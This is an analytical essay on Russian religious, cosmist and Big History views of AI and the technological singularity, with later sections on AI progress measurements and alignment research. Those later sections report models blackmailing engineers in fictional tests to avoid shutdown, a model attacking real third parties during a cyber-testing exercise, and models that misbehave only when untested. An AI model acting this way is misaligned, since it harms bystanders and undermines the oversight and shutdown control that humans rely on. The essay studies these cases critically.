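Kirill gave his most alarming speech on 26 November 2026 at the World Russian People's Council, a nationalist assembly that he heads. Vesti reports him as saying that the scientists who develop AI were themselves warning about it, and that AI might conclude that people were a "superfluous link" in the chain of production. He called it a force more powerful than nuclear energy. According to Kommersant, he said that people can keep AI under their own control (*upravlenie*) only through will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of preserving these. He added that a life of unlimited consumption destroys both, and that God would give Christians the task of taming AI.

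Kirill had told the Duma that a machine able to learn as people do would outperform ordinary human intelligence, so he needed a human advantage other than intelligence. Will and morality could help before such a machine exists, since engineers with strong consciences might refuse to build it and officials might refuse to hand decisions to it. Kirill agrees with Nazaretyan that restraint must keep up with power, though Nazaretyan thought religions had become part of the danger because they divide people into friends and foes. But once a system is more capable than its makers and pursues a goal they did not intend, their virtue does not change that goal, and even a devout engineer would need to know how to find and correct the fault.

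Little of this is specifically Russian. Internetua's report on Kirill's speech notes that Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical in May 2026, and warned that it could hollow out the middle class and concentrate wealth in a few hands. Kirill differed in presenting Russia as the alternative to a "civilisation of consumption". He did not explain why Russian developers, who compete for many of the same customers with many of the same methods, would build less tempting AI.

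### Dugin's singularity

Dugin is more hostile to modern technology than most of the Club. Sorgner reports in *Philosophies of Transhumanism* that Dugin calls transhumanism an idea of the devil. In *The Great Awakening vs the Great Reset* (2021), Dugin describes the singularity as the last stage of liberalism. He argues that liberals have spent centuries freeing the individual from every shared identity. In his account, they first attacked the universal Church, then estates and nations, and then made sex a matter of choice. The only shared identity left is membership of the human species, he says, so the next step is to make that optional too, through genetic engineering, cyborgs and artificial intelligence. He expects the singularity within a few decades, when machines match human beings.

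Dugin fears what the makers of AI want, whereas Yudkowsky fears that a machine will do something its makers never wanted. If an AI obeyed its owners perfectly, harmed nobody, and offered everyone a painless way to merge with it, the alignment problem would be solved. If most people then accepted the offer, Dugin would see this as the catastrophe he fears. But if pious Russian engineers built a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal, it could kill everyone, and nothing in Dugin's history of liberalism would help them prevent this.

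Dugin's account is strongest where it raises a question that alignment research leaves open, which is whether people could lose something important by getting what they ask for. His history is much weaker. Each step he describes had liberal opponents, and a person can support freedom of religion without wanting to become a cyborg. The Soviet Union, which was not liberal, also had enthusiasts for remaking human beings. The fear is not unique to Russia either. Sorgner notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, shares it, and that Bannon and Dugin met in Rome in 2018 and discussed their liking for traditionalism.

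Dugin's readers connect him with the religious philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev (1874–1948), whom Lenin's government expelled in 1922. I. A. Ivanyushkin (2019) uses Berdyaev and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that no machine can reproduce the spiritual element in a person. On this view, AI replaces the human kind of being with a different, inhuman one. Retraining a model on Russian texts would not answer this objection, because it applies to any machine, even one that repeats Christian doctrine.

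Berdyaev's thought is hard to reconcile with state control of technology. In his last book he divided humanity's relations with nature into five periods. Anisin (2021), in *Humanity and the Disruption of the Cosmos*, explains that in the fourth, which includes the present, people gain enormous power over nature and become slaves to their own discoveries as technology merges with an all-powerful state. Berdyaev called the power of technology the final form of "the realm of Caesar", his name for political authority. By his standard, an AI under strict state control would be a sign of humanity's enslavement to technology. He hoped for a fifth period in which state power would dissolve.

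### Whether Fedorov can be Orthodox

The Club presents Fedorov's programme as a Christian alternative to transhumanism, but in Orthodox teaching God will raise all the dead, transform their bodies and judge them, whereas Fedorov wanted scientists to reassemble the dead from particles. The theologian Georges Florovsky argued in *Ways of Russian Theology* (1937) that most of Fedorov's assumptions were not Christian at all, because he relied on human technique instead of grace.

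Fedorov's defenders can repeat his own answer, that God raises the dead through people. Christ told his disciples to raise the dead, and the Church does not accuse surgeons of usurping God's power when they restart a heart. These examples show that a Christian may fight death by technical means, but not that technology can accomplish what the Creed promises. A patient whose heart restarts will still die later and still needs salvation, and Fedorov's method would produce at best a very long life.

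The Church's leadership has shown little interest in the Club's cosmism when speaking about AI. Kirill mentioned neither Fedorov nor cosmism in his Duma speech or his address to the Supreme Church Council. He also fears that technology may help bring about what the Bible warns of, while the Club looks forward to a technical triumph that will help to fulfil a biblical promise.

### How much influence these conservatives have

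Faure lists considerable evidence that the Club has powerful supporters. The presidential administration has paid part of its costs. The air force named a strategic bomber "Izborsk" after it in 2014. Prokhanov showed a film about Russia's scientific and spiritual mission in the Duma in July 2019, and the same year the president of the Constitutional Court, Valery Zorkin, quoted an advocate of cosmism in a speech about "universal salvation". The Church also has access to powerful people. Its spokesman Vladimir Legoida said in November 2026 that Patriarch Kirill and German Gref had recently spent much of a meeting on AI. Gref heads Sber, Russia's largest bank and a leading AI developer. According to Kommersant, Legoida added that Gref was surprised by how well the patriarch understood the details.

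The Club's access does not prove that it had influence. Scholars such as Marlène Laruelle and Mark Galeotti think the Kremlin uses conservative ideas cynically, to justify what it would do anyway. The dates give this view some support. Shcherbak quotes an article from December 1999, more than twelve years before the Club existed, in which Vladimir Putin wrote that a great power now shows its might more by leading in advanced technology than by military strength. In 2009 President Dmitry Medvedev still expected technical progress to make Russian politics freer. After Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, officials kept the ambition for technical progress but no longer expected it to bring political freedom.

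Faure is cautious about the Club's influence, despite its powerful friends. The authorities promoted the Club at some times and demoted it at others, and by 2022 it had become more of a private lobby. They also kept more liberal groups available, so that they could choose among several justifications as circumstances changed. Faure still sees ideas as more than decoration. In her account, shared beliefs hold together groups of officials, officers and writers, which then compete for money and attention. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine put into practice the idea of Russia as an imperial power, which the Club had promoted for years, but the government may have had its own reasons for invading.

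A recent official project shows how selectively the state can use conservative ideas. In 2025 think tanks close to the presidential administration began recruiting "social architects" to promote traditional values using opinion surveys, large data sets and AI. Shcherbak notes that Dugin sat on the presidium of the field's first international conference, where a speaker said that the future of society "is designed". According to Vedomosti, Kirill said in November 2026 that one of AI's main dangers is its ability to find a mass audience's weak points and use them to influence people. The social architects could use the same ability to spread the values he preaches.

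## Is the acceleration a law, and what follows its end date?

Dugin, Alexey Turchin and Panov agree on very little, but all three expect a singularity within decades. Only the Big Historians, including Panov, offer a law as the reason, and Turchin borrowed it from them. Panov and Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to lists of major turning points, and their curves become infinite between 2004 and 2029. These curves are evidence about evolution only if the lists reflect what happened rather than just how people remember the past.

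### How a list can produce the curve

Suppose a historian in the year 2000 has no theory about acceleration but thinks older events have to be more important to deserve a mention. The historian picks one event from 50 years ago, one from 100, one from 200, and so on, doubling the distance each time.

| Years before 2000 | Years to the next event | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 1/800 |
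| 800 | 400 | 1/400 |
| 400 | 200 | 1/200 |
| 200 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 50 | 1/50 |

In every row, the rate is 2 divided by the age of the event. The formula is y = 2/(2000 − t), which is almost the same as Korotayev's formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list, y = 2.054/(2029 − t). With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a straight line with a slope of −1. This pattern depends very little on what actually happened. If great changes had come at a steady rate of one every decade, this historian would still have produced the same list by leaving out more and more of the older ones. A historian following the same rule in 1500 would have put the end date in 1500.

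The slope is −1 whatever the constant ratio between the ages of successive events. If every event is r times as old as the next, the rate is r/(r − 1) divided by the age. An irregular list would also fit closely. Dates from 50 years to four billion years ago cover almost eight powers of ten, so even if every gap were twice or half as long as the rule requires, R² would still be about 0.98. The real lists are more regular than that, with an R² of 0.999. But their compilers decided which events to leave out, and dropping an event because it came too soon after another makes a list more regular.

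The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suggested that people might choose events in this way perhaps because history books give as much room to the period from four to eight lifetimes ago as to the period from two to four. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the arrival of printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber's own list converged in 2040, and he warned readers that he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see it happen.

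In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argues that anyone who drew such a graph in 1800 would have found the singularity in 1800. A true hyperbola, however, has the same end date no matter when it is calculated. Panov's list allows a rough check. With his factor of 2.67, the time left after any transition is the last gap divided by 1.67. An observer who knew only the events up to the first cities would have expected the end in about 500 BCE. Adding the Iron Age empires moves the date to about 900 CE, and adding the start of the Middle Ages moves it to 1250. After the transition of 1500 it is 2100, and after those of 1830, 1950 and 1991 it is 2028, 2022 and 2016. The end date moves later at first, as Kelly would expect, then becomes much steadier, which fits Panov's view, though he knew about all these events when he chose them.

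### How independent the lists are

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked separately and still got nearly the same curve. He found that 27 of Panov's 30 sources were in Russian, while Modis used only Western work in English. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few of them match.

This rules out copying, but Panov and Modis may still share a habit in how they choose milestones. If the selection objection is right, any list compiled this way will have a slope near −1, whatever its compiler has read. Panov's sources also included Diakonoff, Kapitsa and Nazaretyan, who already believed that history was speeding up. The agreement on the end date depends mostly on the last few entries, which are similar in both lists. Each has a milestone in 1950, though under different names, and the next comes in 1991 in Panov's list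 and in 1995 in Modis's.

A count that requires no judgement about importance would be better evidence. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) looked at American patents. The number of patents has grown only exponentially since the late nineteenth century, which implies no end date. Patents depend on law and business as well as invention, so they cannot settle the matter, but nobody picked them to fit a curve.

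Bellina and colleagues also refitted both lists, using a model in which new things arise from combinations of old ones. M things have about 2^M possible combinations, so each addition brings the next one sooner. The model produces a hyperbola with an end date if time is continuous, but no end date if time moves in steps. For example, a quantity might start at 1 and grow each year by its square divided by 100. The continuous version becomes infinite in year 100. In yearly steps, the quantity is only about 30 in year 100 and reaches tens of thousands by year 107, but it always stays finite.

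Bellina and colleagues conclude that the end date is almost no guide to when real limits will slow growth, since the model contains no limits. They also find the dates very uncertain, which weakens the forecasts more than it weakens the trend itself. They did not check whether a list compiled using the doubling rule would have fitted just as well.

They also object that earlier authors treated the population curve and the milestone curve as one process, although the hyperbola describes the number of people in the first and the rate of new milestones in the second. Korotayev has an answer for the human part of the list. His colleague Alexey Fomin calculated that world population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one transition and the next, which is roughly the factor by which the gaps between transitions shrank. The number of people and the rate of transitions would then rise together.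 That can't explain why the curve also fits the billions of years before people existed.

### Modis against the runaway curve

Modis compiled the milestones that Kurzweil used, but he rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*, he complains that Kurzweil neither defines his terms precisely nor estimates his uncertainties. His more important objection is that an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, fits the same points. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) finds that the S-curve and the runaway curve describe the past about equally well, except for the most recent point, where the runaway curve is too high. The runaway curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis saw none of them. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

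Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. That is 28 years after his previous milestone, in 1995. The gap is almost exactly halfway between the roughly 17 years implied by Korotayev's hyperbola and the 38 implied by Modis's S-curve, but it depends on a single event that Modis dated by his own judgement. He expects the next milestone around 2050.

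Modis's method has the same weaknesses as the methods he criticises. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important and calculates the complexity each one adds from the length of the gap after it, so he has no separate measure of complexity. The decline he predicts follows from his choice of an S-curve, as he acknowledges. For the 2025 paper he added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them, but a language model's output is hardly independent of the books it was trained on.

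He takes the selection objection seriously. Someone once told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of the internet. He replies that people remember the greatest events, and that his fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten one. This may be true, but it means that a law of human development depends mainly on six dates.

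### The population formula

World population is a fairer test, because nobody has to decide what counts as a person. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of it, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals compete more as their numbers grow, whereas people can communicate and combine against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was

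N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, and the 0.87 gives 13 November.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was still above the formula's prediction. But the formula then required growth of 3% a year, and actual growth was about half that. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that the growth rate peaked at just over 2% in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020. Total population therefore still seemed to fit the formula about twenty years after the growth rate had stopped following it.

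The demographic transition broke the trend. Better food, clean water and vaccines first lowered death rates, especially among children, while birth rates stayed high, so population grew very fast. Then birth rates fell too, because parents could expect their children to survive, contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid jobs, and raising children cost more in cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that growing technical power would keep raising population growth, but above a certain level of prosperity people used that power to have smaller families. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

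Von Foerster didn't believe that population would become infinite, as Time magazine reported. He and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level, and they thought it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Birth rates have since fallen by at least that much, mostly without compulsion, though China imposed limits.

Korotayev regards the formula as a partial success because it implied that the old pattern had to end. But any hyperbolic trend has to end before the date at which its formula becomes infinite. This formula didn't explain the break, which came about fifty years before that date.

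The formula did pass one test that Panov's list largely fails, since data from earlier periods would have given roughly the same end date. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have calculated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures are margins of error around one date. Bellina and colleagues instead read them as the time left until each predicted doomsday, which would make this another singularity that always seemed near. Population growth probably was close to hyperbolic for many centuries, but the forecast still failed.

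### A planetary turning point or a feedback loop

Korotayev and Good both expect the present course to change, but for unrelated reasons. Korotayev treats life, population and technology as parts of one planetary process, and uses the dates of its past transitions to estimate roughly when its course must change. Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that can design better machines. It could begin in one industry, and it does not depend on when earlier transitions such as the Cambrian explosion took place.

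Whether Good's loop runs away depends on how much each doubling of AI capability speeds up research and how much more research the next doubling requires. If research becomes s times faster but the next doubling requires d times as much of it, that doubling takes d/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to five years. If d is 1.8 instead, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research. Evidence of that speedup is therefore not enough to show that the loop will run away.

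Korotayev expects technology to slow along with population growth, but on Good's account machines can replace the missing inventors. A long shortage of chips would hold back Good's loop but should barely affect a four-billion-year trend. Good's account also allows AI to advance quickly while population and, for a time, world output hardly change.

Korotayev's own milestones also don't support the slowdown that he dates to about 1973 from population figures. His curve for Panov's list implies a gap of 41 years after 1950, which matches the list's gap from 1950 to 1991, so the last point lies on the accelerating curve. Korotayev and LePoire concede that Big Historians still disagree on whether change will speed up, slow down, level off or collapse at the singularity. The law is compatible with all four outcomes, so it gives little guidance about the future.

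### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growth in world output, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the UN's projection for world population.

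| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About tenfold a year | 3.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| World output | 2.5% a year | 28 years |
| World population | 0.83% a year | 84 years |

METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, so progress has sped up. The record looks more like one exponential curve followed by a steeper one than like a hyperbola, though two growth rates are too few to be sure. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before a fixed end date, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would put that date about seven months away. By the same rule, a steady seven-month doubling time would have kept the date 14 months away throughout the earlier period, when it should have been getting closer.

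The laboratories' reports conflict on whether AI is speeding up research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the strongest evidence of a speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, twice the share in March, but succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

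Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capabilities index had risen steadily, and it attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is new or too small to show in the index.

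AI has clearly become useful in AI research, and at Anthropic it has probably raised the pace. But a single doubling of speed is not enough for an explosion, which requires each speed-up to bring the next one sooner. Money and hardware could also explain some of the speed-up. Growth in new chip capacity has slowed since 2023, when it was about sixfold a year, so hardware alone is a less likely cause. But Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

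World output shows no sign of explosive growth. Zawya reports that the UN forecasts growth of 2.5% in 2026, down from an estimated 3.0% in 2025, and expects AI-driven trade and investment to offset only part of the damage from conflict in the Middle East. Population and output are behaving roughly as Korotayev predicted, but the technology he expected to slow down with them is speeding up.

### Observations that could decide between them

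The next three years should help to separate the possibilities. The thresholds below are rough.

| Observation by 2029 | Explosion | Slowdown | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's doubling time | Under two months and still falling | Back to seven months or more | Three to five months |
| AI progress at a laboratory whose computing power and staff stop growing | Keeps speeding up | Nearly stops | Continues at a steady pace |
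| Growth of world output | Over 7% a year | Under 2.5% | 3–4% |

The second row would be the most informative, because it separates the help AI gives from the effect of spending more. Leading laboratories are unlikely to stop growing voluntarily, but one could run the comparison on a smaller scale by giving two teams the same computing budget and letting only one use the newest models. Output is a slower test because factories, power stations and permits take years. Weak growth in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of what was happening inside the laboratories.

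Researchers could test the planetary law now using old books. They could ask readers who have never heard of the hypothesis to mark the most important events in world histories written around 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000, then fit a hyperbola to each set. If each curve ended shortly after its book appeared, the acceleration would be largely a product of memory, but if all four ended in the 2020s, the selection objection would be wrong. Waiting for 2027 and 2029 will not test the law, because Panov and Korotayev already expect the curve to break.

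## Does greater intelligence bring restraint?

Nazaretyan thought the end of the acceleration would go well only if people learned to restrain themselves. His idea of selection gives a reason for hope, because if reckless societies destroy themselves, here and on other planets, any intelligence that has lasted a long time must be self-restraining. A very advanced mind might then be safer than a primitive one. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

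### Survivors and newcomers

Nazaretyan's *Violence and Non-Violence at Different Stages of World History* begins with a remark by the philosopher Grigory Pomerants that history sets people harder and harder moral tasks, and that people must have fulfilled them, or everything would have fallen to pieces long ago. Anyone able to read the remark lives in a world that has survived so far, so that survival is little evidence that people will fulfill the next task.

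Suppose 1,000 civilisations each acquire weapons that could destroy them. A hundred are restrained and have a 90% chance of surviving each crisis. The other 900 are reckless and have a 10% chance.

| | Restrained | Reckless | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first crisis | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one crisis | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After two | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| After three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

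An astronomer who found a civilisation that had survived three crises could be almost certain that it was restrained. But a civilisation facing its first crisis, without knowing whether it is restrained, has only an 18% chance of surviving. Restrained survivors elsewhere do not improve its chances unless it can learn from them how they survived.

Nazaretyan could reply that humanity is not a newcomer, since it has survived many crises. But most of those crises threatened only some societies. Nuclear weapons come closest to a test of the whole planet, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the probability of going 81 years without one would have been under 2%, so the annual risk was probably lower. But the record is also quite consistent with a risk of 0.5% a year, which would mean about a 39% chance of nuclear war over a century.

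Restraint may also apply only within a group. Nazaretyan himself thought that it developed within groups, which turned their violence on outsiders. A machine that killed its makers and then lived peacefully with its own copies for a million years would look to a distant astronomer like an intelligence that restrains itself.

### Whether violence has declined

The hypothesis would gain some support if people had become less violent as their weapons improved. Nazaretyan's bloodshed ratio suggests they did, and the American psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In Pinker's sample of societies without a state, war killed an average of about 524 people per 100,000 a year, compared with about 60 for the whole world in the 20th century, even with genocides and man-made famines included. Pinker also found that the murder rate in England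 fell from between 4 and 100 per 100,000 in the Middle Ages to about 0.8 in the 1950s.

The earliest figures are the least certain. Some anthropologists think that hunter-gatherers rarely fought wars, and that violence rose with the first states and only later fell. If they are right, restraint lagged behind power for thousands of years.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015) object to any conclusion drawn from recent peace in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and found that a few enormous ones dominate the total death toll. As an invented example, suppose small wars kill 100,000 people every year, and each year there is also a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million. The true average is 1.1 million deaths a year, but there is about an even chance that 70 years will pass without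 a great war, and anyone who judged by those years would put the average at 100,000.

Taken at face value, Cirillo and Taleb's data implied that the average war kills an infinite number of people, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the upper limit, the population of the world, became infinite. They fitted a standard formula for extreme events to the rescaled figures and converted the result back. The true average came out at least 1.5 times as high as the average of the recorded wars. Historians' estimates are often poor (those for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths), but the results hold even if a third of the conflicts are missing. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. These wars seem to occur at random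 and at a constant rate. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo writes that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically".

They also object to Pinker's dividing deaths by world population. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 3% of humanity, while the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China killed perhaps 38 million, or 19%. Silaghi-Dumitrescu (2018), in *Arguable Precedence for the World Wars of the Twentieth Century*, likewise finds that the century's wars killed no larger a share of humanity than earlier ones. The number of deaths measures how much people suffered, but the share is the fairer test of restraint because it measures the danger to an average person, and a larger population contains more people who might kill. Even by that measure, Cirillo and Taleb found no reliable decline in war deaths.

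War may also lack a mechanism that restrains it as the killing gets worse. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared the deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of growing. The Second World War killed about 2,100 times as many soldiers as the median war between states since 1823.

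Pinker has replied that he never claimed a great war had become impossible, and that much of his evidence concerns other kinds of violence. This is a good answer for murder. No single murderer can change a country's murder rate much, so the long fall in England's rate cannot be a lucky gap between disasters.

For war, the answer is less certain. Failing to find a trend does not prove there is none. If great wars came once every 50 years on average, the chance of 80 years without one would be 20%. If they had become half as frequent, it would be 45%. A long peace is therefore only weak evidence that great wars have become rarer. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) estimates that battle deaths changed in 1950, but 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. It then combines this estimate with changes in how often books use certain words, a method Pinker suggested. This requires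 the strong assumption that both changed at the same time.

Even a real decline in violence would not show that cleverer people restrain themselves. A reader's summary, *The Better Angels of Our Nature by Steven Pinker*, describes early rulers stopping feuds among their subjects for the same reason that farmers stop fights among their animals, because they lost something with every death. If this account is right, people killed less because somebody stronger stopped them, and that would not restrain a machine stronger than any ruler.

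### Whether selection can reach machines

The selection Nazaretyan describes requires many societies and a long time, and it works only if reckless societies suffer for their recklessness. But developers train an AI model in months, and a model that harms people does not destroy itself by doing so.

Developers do select among models by testing several versions, retraining the ones that misbehave and withdrawing the worst. But they can select only for conduct they observe. If one version misbehaves in one test out of ten and another misbehaves only when it detects that it isn't being tested, they will discard the first and keep the second. And if a catastrophe ended human control, developers could no longer select among models at all.

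Machines may also acquire restraint from human history more directly, through the texts that language models learn from. The people who wrote those texts came from societies that survived, and their laws, religions and quarrels about right and wrong are all in the training data. But so are Dneprov's crabs and a century of other stories about dangerous machines, from which models can learn the opposite of restraint. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic models that had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, the name used in Anthropic's safety training.

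### Whether a better mind would choose better goals

Nazaretyan's formula treats restraint and power as separate quantities, much as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates goals from intelligence. In Nazaretyan's theory, only selection forces restraint and power to rise together.

Followers of the balance hypothesis sometimes suggest a closer connection between intelligence and restraint. *On the Mechanisms of Moral Development in Evolutionary Historical Psychology* cites the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and his followers for a positive link between a person's intellectual and moral development. But children learn to reason and to behave well over the same years, while living among people who love them, punish them and can retaliate, so the link does not show that reasoning produces the good behaviour.

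Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply to the orthogonality thesis in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the case for AI risk relies on two different senses of "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means only skill at finding means to a given end. But a machine that escapes human control by outthinking people in every respect would need general intelligence, and people with general intelligence can also ask whether their ends are worth pursuing. A machine that could redesign the world's factories but could not question why it wanted paper clips would lack this ordinary human ability.

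This reply weakens any confident prediction that a superintelligence would keep its original goal forever, but it does not show that the machine would adopt a better one. Judging whether a goal is worthwhile requires some standard, and people's standards come partly from sympathy, shame and what their parents taught them. A machine without these could reflect at length and still conclude that making paper clips was worthwhile. Müller and Cannon could answer that any sufficiently good reasoner can discover some moral truths, as it can mathematical ones. The machine would still have to care about acting on them, just as a person can find no fault in an argument against eating meat and continue to eat it.

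### What models know and how they behave

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a case of this kind in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious one, it tried to insert harmful code into an uninvolved person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

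In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it continued the attack just as often. A section that plainly forbade the attack had far more effect, though the model still went ahead in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues describe its reasoning as "motivated". For example, it took the target's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was not human. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm.

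This is strong evidence that a system can identify an act as harmful and still carry it out. It does not show that the model wanted to hurt anyone, or that more intelligent models behave worse. The gap depended partly on the wording, and was clear in three models when the question was only whether the target was real. The researchers suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they lacked the training details to check.

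A philosopher might object that the model did not really understand the harm, because real moral understanding would have stopped it. If so, a model can give correct answers without understanding, and developers who relied on intelligence to bring restraint could not tell from those answers whether the model would show any.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to teach restraint to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They gave it several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas.

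| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because that training never put the AI itself in a dilemma. The model also did best overall on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice was essential. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

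Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Good reasons changed the model's conduct more than good examples did, and the change carried over to new situations, as Müller and Cannon might hope. But Anthropic supplied the reasons, and differences in intelligence don't explain why the model behaved differently in the first and last rows of the table. Its conduct depended on what its developers chose to teach. This is closer to Nazaretyan's idea that a culture has to pass on restraint than to the idea that intelligence supplies it. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and that the method would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

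Tests of recent AI models suggest that capability alone does not bring restraint. In UK AISI's simulations, newer Anthropic models attacked less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the replays. But *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. The improvement at Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because the newer models were more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the change was due to that.

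## What should be controlled, and what are humans for?

If intelligence does not reliably bring restraint, people have to decide what to restrain and who should do it. The table summarizes each school's answer, but it simplifies them all. Tsiolkovsky, for example, shared few of Fedorov's reasons.

| School | What drives the acceleration | What needs control | Who should control it | What counts as success |
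|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmism (Fedorov) | Science, once everyone takes part | Nature and death | All the living together | Everyone who ever died is alive again |
| Soviet cybernetics (Glushkov) | Computers and planned investment | The economy | Planners with a national network | A plan that meets everyone's needs |
| Soviet systems analysis (Moiseev) | Growing human power over the biosphere | Actions that threaten survival | Scientists and international institutions | People and the biosphere develop together |
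| Big History | A trend as old as life | Violence and consumption | Societies, through culture and law | Civilisation outlives the acceleration |
| Transhumanism | Medicine and computing | Ageing and death | Private groups, with some help from states | Lives without a fixed limit |
| Extinction research (Alexey Turchin) | Computing power and rivalry between states | Dangerous technology, above all AI | An international laboratory | Humanity survives |
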